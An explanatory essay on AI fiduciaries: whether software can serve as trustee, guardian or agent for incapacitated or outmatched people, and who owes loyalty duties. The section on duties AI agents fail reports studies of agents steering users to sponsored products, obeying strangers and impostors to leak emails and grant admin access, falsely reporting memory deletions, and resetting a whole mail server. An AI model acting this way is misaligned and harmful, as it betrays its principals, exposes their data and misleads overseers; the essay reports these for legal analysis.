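# AI Fiduciaries: Software That Votes, Contracts and Manages Property for People Who Cannot Act for Themselves

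## What a fiduciary is, and when a person cannot act

A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's good. The person for whom the fiduciary acts is called the principal. The law has long dealt with human fiduciaries. An AI fiduciary is an artificial agent with power to vote, make contracts or manage property for a principal. The duty to use that power for the principal's benefit may fall on the software, on the company that makes it or on a human who uses it. Its principals would include people who are ill, absent or very young, and perhaps also healthy adults who cannot keep up with decisions that machines make in fractions of a second.

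Suppose a woman with a house, savings and some shares has a stroke and falls into a coma. A mortgage payment is due, a pipe bursts, a buyer makes an offer on the house that lapses in ten days, and an election she would normally vote in is a month away. For years she has used an AI system to answer her mail, pay her bills and talk over her plans, so it holds a fuller record of her affairs than any relative has. Nothing technical stops such a system from paying the plumber. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's Operator could order groceries and book flights through a web browser as early as January 2025. The harder questions are who gives the software its authority and who checks what it does.

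### The principal-agent problem

Frankel's reference article *fiduciary duties* lists the features that mark a relationship as fiduciary, and Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, quotes a shorter version with four elements. All four were present when the woman was still well and hired a broker to look after her shares. The broker offered a service that takes some expertise. The broker needed power over her money to perform it. That power put the money at risk. Watching the broker closely enough to remove the risk would have cost her more than the service was worth. Frankel notes that nobody hands over $100 for a $5 gain if there is an even chance that the other person will steal the $100. Without some protection, people would forgo services that they badly need.

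Economists call this the principal-agent problem. According to *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014), it arises whenever one person engages another to take discretionary actions that affect the first person's welfare and that the first person cannot fully observe. None of the obvious remedies is adequate. The woman cannot foresee every change in the market, so she cannot write complete instructions for her broker, and a broker limited to instructions could not use the judgement she is paying for. Supervision is difficult because she hired the broker for knowledge of shares that she lacks. Results are an unreliable guide to the broker's conduct, since a bad year may come from a bad market.

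Paying for results helps only in part. Sitkoff gives the example of an estate agent on a 5 per cent commission. Another $100 worth of effort would raise the sale price by $1,000 but earn the agent only $50, so the agent stops, although the agent and the seller together would have gained $900.

Fiduciary law instead leaves the representative free to act and lets the principal examine the conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. This prospect is supposed to keep the representative honest, and the remedies are harsher than those for an ordinary broken contract. Someone who breaks a contract usually pays for the other side's loss and keeps any surplus, so a breach can still be profitable. A disloyal fiduciary must hand over the whole profit, even if the principal lost nothing. Modern courts can add punitive damages to deter fiduciaries who expect never to be found out.

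### Four duties

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act for the principal and not for itself or a third party. Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, cites the executors of the painter Mark Rothko, who let his paintings go for less than the market price to galleries they had ties to. In 1977 a New York court held them liable for what the paintings were worth by the time of the trial.

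Under the duty of care, a fiduciary must use the skill and diligence that the task requires. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, and a specialist must meet the standard of a reasonable specialist. Boine gives the example of a lawyer who passes a client's case to someone incompetent. This breaches the duty even if the lawyer gains nothing and means no harm.

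Legal agents, who act on a principal's instructions, also owe obedience. Kolt takes this rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. The rule requires an agent to follow every lawful instruction and stay within the authority the principal has granted. If the woman had told her broker to keep her savings in the bank, the broker would have breached this duty by buying shares with them, however well the shares did. Most instructions are vaguer, so the agent has to infer what the principal would reasonably want and sometimes has to ask, which is impossible when the principal is in a coma.

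Candour means telling the principal any facts that they would want to know or that bear on the task. In *Adickes v. Andreoli*, a 1980 Texas case that Boxx describes, an artist who had done well in Houston property brought a close friend into a project without disclosing his own other interests in it. The court held the artist liable because he knew that his friend was relying on his knowledge of the market, even though their relationship fitted none of the standard fiduciary categories. The duty of candour is hard to apply to software. Kolt notes that researchers still cannot settle what an AI agent "knows", or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

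Scholars disagree about where these duties come from. Sitkoff argues that a court completes the parties' agreement after the fact by asking what they would have agreed to had they foreseen what happened. The critics whom Boxx surveys reply that a fiduciary holds power over the other person rather than bargaining as an equal, and that courts sometimes impose the duties against the terms of a written contract. The disagreement matters for people who cannot act. A court can try to complete the choices of an adult who once signed a document, but a newborn with an inheritance has made none, so the duties of whoever manages that inheritance must rest on something other than a bargain.

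### Five legal roles

How strict a fiduciary's duties are depends on how much independence the role allows. The table gives the usual American rules for the five roles that matter for people who cannot act for themselves, though state laws differ in detail.

| Role | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What the representative may do | When the principal loses capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | The principal | The principal, at any time | Carry out the principal's instructions | Authority ends |
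| Holder of a durable power of attorney | The principal, in a signed document, while still capable | The principal while capable; after that, a court | Manage the property and business affairs that the document covers | Authority continues, or begins |
| Guardian | A court | A court | Manage the person's affairs under court supervision | This is the usual ground for the appointment |
| Trustee | The person who sets up the trust | A court, or whoever the trust document names | Hold title to the trust property and manage it for the beneficiary | Nothing changes |
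| Voting proxy | A shareholder or member | Usually the same shareholder or member | Cast votes in that company | Depends on the company statute |

An agent takes instructions from the person it acts for, while a trustee takes them only from the trust document. The trust's beneficiaries may monitor the trustee and complain, but they may not give orders. Boxx points out that liability differs too. If an agent signs a repair contract for the woman, she owes the money herself, but if a trustee signs it, she risks only the property in the trust.

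A ward cannot supervise a guardian, so a court does, and it gives the guardian less freedom than a trustee has. In many states a guardian needs permission to sell the ward's house, while a trustee can usually sell a house without it. This supervision has drawbacks, and Boxx calls guardianships cumbersome, intrusive and expensive. The Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006)* (2023), a summary of a model statute, presents the durable power of attorney as the inexpensive choice for people whose assets are too modest to justify a trust before incapacity or a guardianship after it.

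The woman's remaining options depend on what she arranged before the stroke. A durable power requires her signature, and a trust holds only property that someone has already moved into it. If she arranged nothing, a guardian is the only one of the five who could take charge of the house now.

The voting proxy has the narrowest role. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) does not cover people who hold only a company proxy, and leaves that subject to company law. The Act is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL, now the Uniform Law Commission), whose drafts become law only where a state enacts them. Someone who holds a durable power over another person's business interests has broader authority, which includes voting that person's shares or naming a proxy to do so. Neither authority covers that person's vote for public office, which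 election law governs.

### Why a durable power outlives capacity

At common law an agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity. Boxx traces the rule to the assumptions that an agent acts at the principal's direction and that the principal can end the arrangement at any moment. A principal in a coma can neither direct the agent nor end the arrangement. The reasoning is sound, but the rule made the power of attorney useless when people most needed one.

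Virginia changed the rule in 1954 by letting a power of attorney continue through incapacity if the document provided for it. Ten years later, NCCUSL followed with a model act that required the principal to sign before a judge who approved the document, and limited the power to a small amount of property. The drafters explained that a power over unlimited property would need extensive safeguards, and that their expense would defeat the purpose. Only five states adopted that act. The Uniform Probate Code of 1969, another NCCUSL draft, dropped both restrictions, and by 1983 all fifty states allowed durable powers. The 2006 act made every power of attorney durable unless it expressly provides otherwise, because its drafters assumed that most people want a durable power as a hedge against guardianship.

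A durable power therefore operates without the control that the common law treated as essential. The principal exercises her control early, when she chooses the agent and sets the terms, and other people take over some of the supervision once she cannot supervise the agent herself. Under NCCUSL's act, the agent must follow her reasonable expectations as far as the agent knows them and otherwise serve her best interest. Unless the document provides otherwise, the agent must also keep records of every transaction. Her spouse, parents, descendants, heirs and caregiver can ask a court to review the agent's conduct, as can a welfare agency or anyone else who shows enough interest in her welfare. If a court later appoints a guardian for her property, the agent also answers to the guardian but keeps the job unless the court decides otherwise.

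This may not be enough. Few people can demand the agent's accounts without going to court, because the drafters wanted to protect the principal's financial privacy. NCCUSL concedes in its commentary that a court petition may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse of an incapacitated principal. By the early 1990s newspapers were reporting thefts by people who held durable powers, and researchers had begun to survey lawyers, judges and social workers about such abuse. Boxx reports that respondents generally thought it was rare relative to the number of powers in use. This offers little reassurance, because a lawyer hears of a theft only if somebody notices it, and the victim is often unable to. Stricter law has drawbacks too. After Arizona revised its statute in 1998 to expose agents to prosecution for taking benefits that the document did not spell out, some lawyers there steered their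 clients towards trusts.

### Three kinds of inability

NCCUSL's act defines incapacity as an inability to manage property or business affairs for either of two reasons. The person may be impaired in taking in information or in making and communicating decisions, or may be missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return. Grouping these causes makes sense for appointing someone to pay the bills, but they differ a good deal when it comes to controlling the appointee. AI also adds a situation that the definition does not cover.

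The woman in the coma lacks capacity, as does an infant or a person with advanced dementia. She cannot instruct, check or dismiss anyone. But she may have signed a durable power of attorney, and she has left years of evidence about what she wants. An infant has left no such evidence and could never have appointed anyone. The infant will probably grow up and be able to demand an account of what the fiduciary did, while the woman may never be able to.

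People usually hire an agent because they are away or busy, for example when they are travelling for work or have no time to deal with a tenant. They can still telephone with new instructions, read the accounts and dismiss the agent by email, so the usual law of agency works as intended. Of the three kinds of inability, this is the only one in which the principal keeps those controls. A traveller who goes missing can no longer give instructions, however, which is presumably why the act treats a missing person much like a patient in a coma.

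A person of sound mind may also be unable to act because she is outmatched. Suppose the woman recovers and goes home, and finds that her bank, her insurer and her electricity supplier now have AI agents that revise their offers to her hundreds of times a day. She cannot follow what is happening, and if she takes on an AI representative to answer them, she cannot follow what it does either. Kolt argues that the traditional ways of monitoring an agent may fail when AI agents work at unprecedented speed and scale or act in ways that people find surprising. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of machines whose actions are so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before those actions are complete.

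The outmatched principal still has full legal capacity. She can choose a representative, set its aims, forbid it to deal with the house, cap its spending, demand reports, dismiss it and sue. But she has lost the ability to check a particular decision or step in before it takes effect, and perhaps to tell whether it was a good one. Her position is partly that of a client who cannot judge a lawyer's work, and Sitkoff observes that the lack of skill that leads people to hire an expert also stops them from monitoring the expert. Speed makes the problem worse, because the representative may make a thousand more transactions before she dismisses it. She also needs grounds for dismissal, and her evidence is poor. Luck distorts results, the representative's own reports may not be candid, and a second opinion at that speed would probably have to come from another machine.

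Fiduciary law exists because principals cannot watch closely, but it depends on someone being able to review the fiduciary's conduct afterward. A client can read a statement, grow suspicious and go to court. A woman who never wakes cannot do that, and an outmatched adult may read the whole record without seeing the disloyalty in it. Someone else has to review the record on their behalf, and American courts treat the possibility of review as essential to a trust. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), which Sitkoff discusses, a trust document barred any court from reviewing the trustees' decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court reviewed them anyway, reasoning that a trust without binding obligations is closer to an outright gift of the property. By the same reasoning, an AI system that managed the woman's house while nobody could review its decisions would hold the house much as an owner does.

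## Whether software can be a trustee, guardian or legal agent

In American and English law, only a person can hold a fiduciary office, and "person" here means anything the law allows to have rights and owe duties. Companies and governments qualify, but no AI system does so far, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Whether software should qualify is a harder question, and much of the debate goes back to a 1992 essay by the legal theorist Lawrence Solum.

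### A trustee replaced in three stages

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked what should happen if a settlor, the person who sets up a trust, tried to appoint a computer program as trustee. In his scenario, the program takes on the trustee's role gradually.

At stage one, the software does routine work for a human trustee who looks after many simple trusts. It places investment orders, pays the beneficiaries, redirects the payments when one of them dies and files the tax returns. The human still decides how to invest and checks that the software has followed the trust document.

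By stage two, such programs invest better than people. Settlors start requiring trustees to follow the program's advice, because trusts whose trustees overrule it tend to do worse. One human can administer tens of thousands of trusts, mostly by signing what the program prepares. Even a threatened lawsuit leads only to a form letter to the trust's attorneys.

At stage three, a settlor does without a human trustee. This saves a fee and removes the risk that the trustee will embezzle the money or lose it by overriding the program.

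No step in the sequence looks reckless, but by the end of stage two the human exercises little judgement. Solum thought stage two was probably lawful. American trust law restricted delegation by trustees, but a settlor could waive the restriction, and a court might treat the program as an instrument or as part of the trust's terms. Stage three requires the program to hold title to the property. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, a 1959 summary of American law, allowed individuals, governments and corporations to be trustees. It even allowed infants and "insane persons", so the legal capacity to be a trustee did not depend on the ability to do the job.

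### Answering for a breach

A trustee who loses the trust's money through carelessness must repay it, and one who steals it can go to prison. A program owns nothing, so it can't repay a loss, and it can't be jailed. Solum replies that insurance could compensate the beneficiaries for carelessness if an insurer would cover the program at a reasonable price, and that the premium might even be lower than a human trustee's.

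That reply depends on finding an insurer. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a study of AI systems as managers of business firms, doubts that insurance would be enough. Insurers have little experience of losses caused by AI managers, so they would charge high premiums and set caps on payouts that might be too low. Insurance also works best when losses are frequent and small, but a program that runs tens of thousands of trusts could make the same mistake in all of them at once. Rhee would therefore add a fund, paid for by the firms that use AI managers, to cover claims that insurance does not.

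Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing. Solum answers that punishment exists largely to deter, that a program incapable of stealing needs no deterrent, and that its honesty is a reason to prefer it. But Solum assumes the program is honest. He concedes in a footnote that a more capable system might break the law on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information obtained from other AI systems. The assumption suited the expert systems of 1992, which followed rules that people had written. Developers train today's language models instead of writing their rules, and they cannot promise that the models will not steal.

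Solum also considers punishing a program because it deserves it or to teach the public a lesson, and finds that neither reason makes much sense. It is unclear what would even count as punishing a program. Corporations raise a similar problem, but courts fine them anyway, and their owners bear the cost. Fines could work the same way for an AI trustee, but only if its owner has enough money at stake to care.

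### Judgement in cases nobody foresaw

Solum uses an example from the *Restatement* in which a settlor directs the trustee to invest in Imperial Russian government bonds. After a revolution, the new government repudiates the bonds, and a court will tell the trustee to stop buying them. Solum imagines a program serving as trustee and buying more because the price has fallen.

Better drafting would prevent some of these failures, but no drafter can anticipate everything. The trust document could also transfer the trust to a human whenever the program cannot carry out its terms, though this works only if the program detects the problem. Solum's remaining reply was that a future system might cope with such situations itself. In 1992 this meant solving the frame problem, roughly the problem of getting a machine to work out which facts matter when circumstances change. The reply is more plausible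 now, since a current language model with access to the news would hardly miss a revolution. Such a model's reliability is still in doubt, because a trustee for someone in a coma has to detect every such change for years, with no principal able to notice what it misses.

A trustee must also be impartial between beneficiaries. Suppose a trust pays income to a widow for life and the capital to her stepson when she dies. The widow has an unexpected need, and the trustee can meet it only by choosing investments that pay more now and grow less. No formula determines what impartiality requires here. Solum notes that American courts usually let such a decision stand if the trustee made it in good faith. That standard is easy for a human trustee to meet, but it is an odd one to apply to software because good faith is a state of mind.

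Lawsuits would be even harder for the program, which would have to decide whether to settle and whether its own lawyers were running up unnecessary fees. Solum points out that human trustees are often bad at this too, and suggests several solutions. A human could take over during the case. The program could be bound to follow its lawyers' advice, although then nobody would be checking the lawyers. Or the trust could end automatically when someone sues, but Solum admits that the beneficiaries could then never enforce their rights. By the reasoning of the Delaware court in *McNeil*, an arrangement that beneficiaries cannot enforce is hardly a trust.

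Solum finds it strange to call a human the real trustee just because that person must stand by for emergencies. A program might run thousands of trusts for decades without ever calling on its human substitute, who might never have heard of them. Solum seems right about how we use the word "trustee", but that matters less to a principal who cannot act, because her protection depends on somebody knowing when to call the substitute.

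Solum concluded that at least some AI systems would have to be good enough to serve as general trustees before the law allowed any to serve, because American law had no category of limited-purpose trustee. Anyone allowed to run the simplest trust was also allowed to run the most complex. Solum saw advantages in creating a limited category for simple trusts, but not for programs that couldn't keep a trust running if someone sued.

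### What the law says now

*Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, by Powell, quotes a comment in the 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment classes programs, like tools and animals, as instrumentalities of the people who use them. It says this is the case "at present", which Powell reads as allowing for the classification to change. Powell argues that the drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and that the law should recognise systems able to handle situations nobody planned for.

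The same rule applies to powers of attorney. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the American model statute, defines an agent as a "person", a word it extends to companies and other legal entities but not to things. Illinois has its own statute, and Mondaq's *Illinois Amends Power Of Attorney Law To Better Protect Third Parties* explains that since January 2025 a bank there may not reject a power of attorney merely because it names an entity as agent. The bank may still ask the agent to certify under penalty of perjury that the principal is alive and has not revoked the power, and may refuse to deal with an agent who will not. Software could not give that certification because it cannot commit perjury and, unlike a company with officers, has nobody to sign for it.

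Guardianship law is no more open to software. The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (2017), another American model statute, describes both the guardian and the conservator, who manages property, as a person appointed by a court. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) reports that most American states accept only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, as trustees. In Canada, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), rejecting the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

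Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) describes a bill meant to stop companies from shifting blame onto their software, and lists Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri as states where similar bans have passed or been proposed. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood" (quoted in Institute for Family Studies, 2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a similar plan.

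*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a legal entity, under consideration in Delaware, through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial scheme. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina has floated the idea of "non-human corporations". Under the American agency rules, an entity's capacity to be an agent depends on the law that created it, so a statute like the one proposed in Delaware could remove the obstacle that software is not a legal person, though it would not show that the entity was fit to look after anyone.

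### Brown's case against, and the case from purpose

In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown (2025) argues that the law of England and Wales rules out an AI trustee and is right to do so. Brown's legal argument is that AI has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a trustee's duties or pay compensation for breaching them. A trustee also cannot delegate discretion to it. The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees appoint agents, nominees and custodians, but Brown reads it as assuming that all of these are legal persons.

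The other half goes through the duties to show that each needs human judgement. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), a man's widow was entitled to 46 eightieths of his shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay. After she died, her heir asked the trustee to hand those shares over. A simple calculation supported the heir's claim, but the block carried control of the company and was worth more than 46 eightieths of the total value. The court had all the shares sold instead, in fairness to the other beneficiaries. Under *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), trustees must get the best price for trust property but may refuse a higher bid for good reason. Brown suggests one such reason is that the bidder may be unable to pay. Brown would confine AI to operational work such as keeping accounts, calculating what each beneficiary is owed and analysing markets. A human trustee would make every discretionary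 decision and be accountable for it.

Brown's account of current law is hard to fault, but the cases are weaker evidence about what AI can do. A language model trained on the law reports can explain the reasoning in *Duker* about why a controlling block is worth more, although Brown says that such decisions are beyond AI's current capabilities. Brown's point about responsibility is stronger. If the software recommends a company and fails to detect that the trustee owns shares in it, the trustee is still liable for the conflict of interest, whereas nobody would be liable if there were no trustee.

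In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li cares less about whether an AI meets a theoretical definition of a fiduciary than about whether it achieves the objectives the law assigns to the role. Li adapts a remark by the law professor Eugene Volokh about robot judges, arguing that society needs compassionate judgement but that the judge need not be compassionate. Li's subject is the company board, where directors who are supposed to be independent often are not. An AI director has no friends on the board and no career to protect, and Li would give it duties of care and loyalty suited to the way it works.

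This is the right test, but it is demanding, because one of the law's objectives is that somebody should answer to the beneficiary when things go wrong. A system that invests well but answers to nobody achieves only part of that purpose. Li's artificial director would also sit on a board with human directors who can question its advice, a safeguard that an incapacitated person lacks. Even in that setting, Li concedes, it would handle difficult ethical dilemmas poorly and might come to dominate the discussion.

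### Keeping a human in the office

The easiest way around the bar on software trustees is Solum's stage two, in which a human remains trustee and the software does the work. Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that American law already permits this for investments. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute that most states have adopted in some version, lets a trustee delegate investment and management functions if the trustee chooses the agent carefully, sets terms that fit the purposes of the trust, and reviews the agent's work periodically. Palkowski suggests that for software this means studying its track record and conflicts of interest, listing the assets it may buy, and checking it again after each update. Careful selection is hard to prove when a system's reasoning is opaque.

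Palkowski relies on the fact that the Act neither defines "agent" nor says that an agent must be human. But the Act also expects the agent to owe a duty of reasonable care. A trustee who has met the three conditions is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions, as a Pennsylvania court held in *In re Estate of Cooper* (2005). If software counted as the agent, a careful trustee would be excused and the software could not be sued, so the beneficiary would bear the loss. It makes more sense to treat the company that supplies the system as the agent, or to treat the software as a tool and leave the trustee fully liable. Either way, the delegation covers investment and management, but not deciding which beneficiary should get the money.

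A bolder approach is to have software direct a limited liability company (LLC), which is a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that American LLC statutes already let a company's operating agreement give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. Powell warns that any state legislature could block this approach by amending its statute.

Rhee would allow AI managers openly, but with conditions. They could run only private firms that are not corporations and are not large enough to matter to society as a whole. Each firm would register with the federal government and report to a regulator, so that everyone dealing with the firm knew that an AI was managing it. The firm would need capital or insurance to cover any harm the AI might do. A majority of the other managers or owners could remove the AI at any time, regardless of the firm's own agreement.

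Registration and funding would carry over to trusts fairly easily, but removal would not, because the rule assumes owners who can notice trouble and vote. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, a later chapter by Rhee (2026), again relies on owners who monitor the AI and keep the power to dismiss it. For someone who lacks capacity, a court or a named relative would have to hold that power.

### The roboagent

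The proposal closest to the case of the woman in the coma concerns medical care. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, considers patients who appoint a chatbot as their agent in an advance directive, the document that names who should make medical decisions if the patient no longer can. The chatbot might be a personal companion the patient has talked to for years, or a general system with no training on the patient's values. The essay examines the implications for consent, bias, the family's trust and doctors' wellbeing, and calls for the law to define such an agent's status.

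The advantage of a roboagent over a program imposed by a court or company is that the patient chose it while she was well. But her choice does not give it legal standing. Where a statute requires the agent to be a person, a doctor who operates on a chatbot's authorization may have no valid consent. Her choice also covers only the system that existed when she made it. If she chose it at fifty, the developer may have replaced the model several times by the time she is eighty, and she may no longer be able to object.

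She can get most of the benefit under current law by naming her sister as her agent and directing her to consult the chatbot before any serious decision. The hospital then has a person to talk to, and the sister can disregard the chatbot's answer if it seems wrong. But this does not help the patient if she has no sister or friend to name, which is when a roboagent would matter most.

### Forty years after the settlor's death

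Murphy and a colleague, David Hirsch, propose a trustee trained to decide as the settlor would have. It would learn from the settlor's emails, journals, social media posts and answers to hypothetical questions. The idea is attractive because circumstances can change after a settlor dies. Beryl Buck left a fortune to the needy of one Californian county, and it grew so much after her death that her trustees wanted to spend some of it elsewhere. Joseph Pulitzer told his family to keep his newspaper, *The World*, which later lost money. In both cases a court had to guess what the settlor would have wanted.

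Since software cannot be the trustee, Murphy suggests appointing an LLC whose operating agreement obliges its human manager to follow the system. The LLC would still have to qualify as a trustee under state law. Murphy calls the manager a safeguard against the system's errors, but the manager could correct them only if free to refuse the system's instructions, and would then really be the one deciding. The system could instead be a trust director, someone outside the trusteeship who instructs the trustee. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* warns that in many American states a director need not be a fiduciary, and a trustee who follows the director's instructions is not liable.

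Suppose a man dies in 2027 leaving $2 million in such a trust. The income goes to his granddaughter for life, the trustee may also spend capital on her health, and her cousins get what is left when she dies. In 2067 she is 45 and has had a stroke. A new treatment can regrow the damaged part of her brain and let her work again, but it often changes patients' tastes and some of their memories. It costs $600,000. At a return of 4 per cent, paying for it would cut her income from $80,000 a year to $56,000 and the cousins' share by 30 per cent.

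The system searches the grandfather's records and finds that he once sold a boat to pay for his brother's heart operation. He also refused aggressive treatment for his own cancer and complained about relatives who "ate the capital". Nothing he wrote concerns a treatment that might alter the person it cures. The system could predict either answer, depending on how it weighs the sale of the boat against the complaints, and nobody can ask him which is right. His views might also have changed if he had not died in 2027, since he would have had forty years to get used to such treatments and to know his granddaughter as an adult. To account for those years, the system would have to invent the experiences that changed his mind.

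A system built to reproduce the grandfather's opinions also puts him back in charge, however accurately it predicts them. The trustee owes its duties to the granddaughter and her cousins. The grandfather's intentions help to show what "health" means in his document and what the trust is for, but he left the decision about capital to a trustee who would know the facts at the time. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* observes that succession has always required one generation to stop deciding so that the next could learn to decide. Murphy raises the same worry about control from the grave, and adds that a settlor who keeps too much control may lose the trust's tax advantages. The conflict is much smaller when someone sets up a trust for her own old age, because she is both settlor and beneficiary.

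The grandfather's records would still be useful to a human trustee, who could read the letter about the boat while the system pointed out the complaints that weigh against it. The trustee would then ask the doctors how likely the treatment is to work, ask the granddaughter whether she accepts the risk to her memory, and hear from the cousins. "Health" clearly covers treatment for a stroke, and $56,000 a year plus a salary would probably leave her better off than $80,000 without one. On those facts the trustee should probably pay. If the trustee refuses, she can challenge the decision in court, and a living person can be questioned about it.

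## Who owes the duty of loyalty when the representative is a commercial product

Since software cannot hold a fiduciary office, somebody else has to owe the duties. Deciding who is difficult because several companies are involved in the woman's AI representative. One trains the underlying model, a second may run it on its servers, and a third builds the app and writes its standing instructions. The app may also draw on tools and data from other firms. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that American agency law assumes one principal and one agent. Human agents have employers and subcontractors too, but the law can treat each link as a separate pair because each person in the chain reasons independently. The company that trains an AI model, however, shapes how it reasons. The woman cannot see or change most of these influences, and she has no contract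 with most of the companies behind them.

### Helpful without being loyal

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within her budget and may never learn of the lower price.

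The agent has done well by the usual standards of AI training. Developers have largely settled on training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where helpfulness means making a clear attempt at the task, as concisely and efficiently as possible. The duty of loyalty also requires that the whole benefit of the transaction go to the principal. A human buyer who chose the more expensive seller because of a side deal would have breached that duty, even if the principal was pleased with the purchase.

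A company can produce this result without retraining the model. Apps routinely send the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see, along with the user's request. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. In one example in those rules, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product. That is reasonable for a shop's own assistant, which works for the seller, but disloyal if the user thinks the agent is shopping on her behalf.

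An agent's loyalty to its user must have limits. Riedl and Desai make an exception for illegal acts, and Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to serve its user could be dangerous. In a harder case, an agent pays more because the seller campaigns against cruelty to animals, a cause that fits the values the agent learned in training. Riedl and Desai count this as disloyal too, although nobody at the company profits. The user pays extra for a cause she may not support.

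### Four duties that AI agents fail

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot meet any of the four main duties of a human agent, including loyalty. A provider can steer the agent towards its commercial partners. In a test by Wu and colleagues, most of the 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Outsiders can also take control of an agent, because it processes everything it reads in the same way and cannot reliably tell its principal's words from a stranger's. Shapira and colleagues documented agents that handed over 124 emails containing bank details and medical records after a stranger presented the request as urgent.

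Disclosure requires an agent to have accurate information about what it has done. One agent that Shapira and colleagues studied reported that it had deleted certain names from its memory, but it had removed them only from a file, and they were still in the session it was working from. A model's stated reasons for a decision may differ from the process that produced it. An agent also cannot tell its principal in advance what a job will cost, because the computing charges for the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs.

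The standard of care for human professionals rests on decades of licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurance. AI agents have no equivalent. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, which is careless by any standard, but most cases will be harder to judge. Benchmarks rank models, but they don't give a court a standard for how careful an agent must be with someone's bank account.

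AI agents fall short on obedience because they miss constraints in long or complex instructions, comply with some harmful requests they should refuse, and may obey an impostor. One agent gave administrator access to an impostor who had only copied the owner's display name.

Liability also cannot enforce these duties against software that has nothing to lose. The rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs fits badly too, because courts applying it ask whether the employee was doing the job or serving some personal purpose, and an AI agent has no personal purposes.

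Better engineering should reduce some of these failures, such as missed instructions and false reports about memory, and Cheong and colleagues accept that the systems may look different within a year. But better engineering would not remove a private instruction to favour one seller, and a more reliable agent would follow that instruction more consistently. The argument shows that the software cannot owe the duties, but companies still might. Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility among those in the supply chain, much as American law divides it among investment advisers, brokers and custodians.

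### A duty imposed by statute

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), recommends that Congress place the duty of loyalty on both the companies that develop AI agents and those that put them into users' hands (deployers). The brief accepts that software cannot owe the duty itself. It also says courts are unlikely to extend agency law to these companies without legislation, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly.

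The duty would apply only where an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, and at first mainly in health care and finance. It is modelled on a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, which treats a company as a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Companies would have to disclose any commercial relationship that might influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. Certain high-stakes actions would need the user's express consent each time.

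These companies also answer to shareholders, who profit when the agent steers the people it represents. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that this conflict already exists in medicine and finance. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives a reason to doubt the comparison. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change the commission and keep giving advice. Many commercial assistants are harder to reform because the user engagement that earns the company money is also closely tied to what the training optimises. Under fiduciary doctrine, a company that can neither remove nor neutralise a conflict has to stop the activity.

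A statute would protect the woman in the coma whether or not she could switch to a rival product, but the consent rule does not work for her because she cannot consent. If her representative wants to accept the offer on her house, either the sale stops or somebody else consents in her place, and the brief does not specify who. Even healthy users may not complain because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues concede, steering is invisible by design and usually costs each victim little. Private lawsuits would therefore not be enough. They also propose requiring companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency. This would help people who cannot complain, but only if the company recognises its own agent's conduct as an incident.

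### Why "information fiduciaries" never became law

The idea of making technology companies fiduciaries is older than AI agents. More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that digital platforms should be "information fiduciaries", owing their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, recalls that Balkin and Zittrain's main example of unfaithful conduct was Google's use of personal data for advertising. Critics objected that the platforms' business conflicted with the duty, that nobody could enforce it across so many users, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation.

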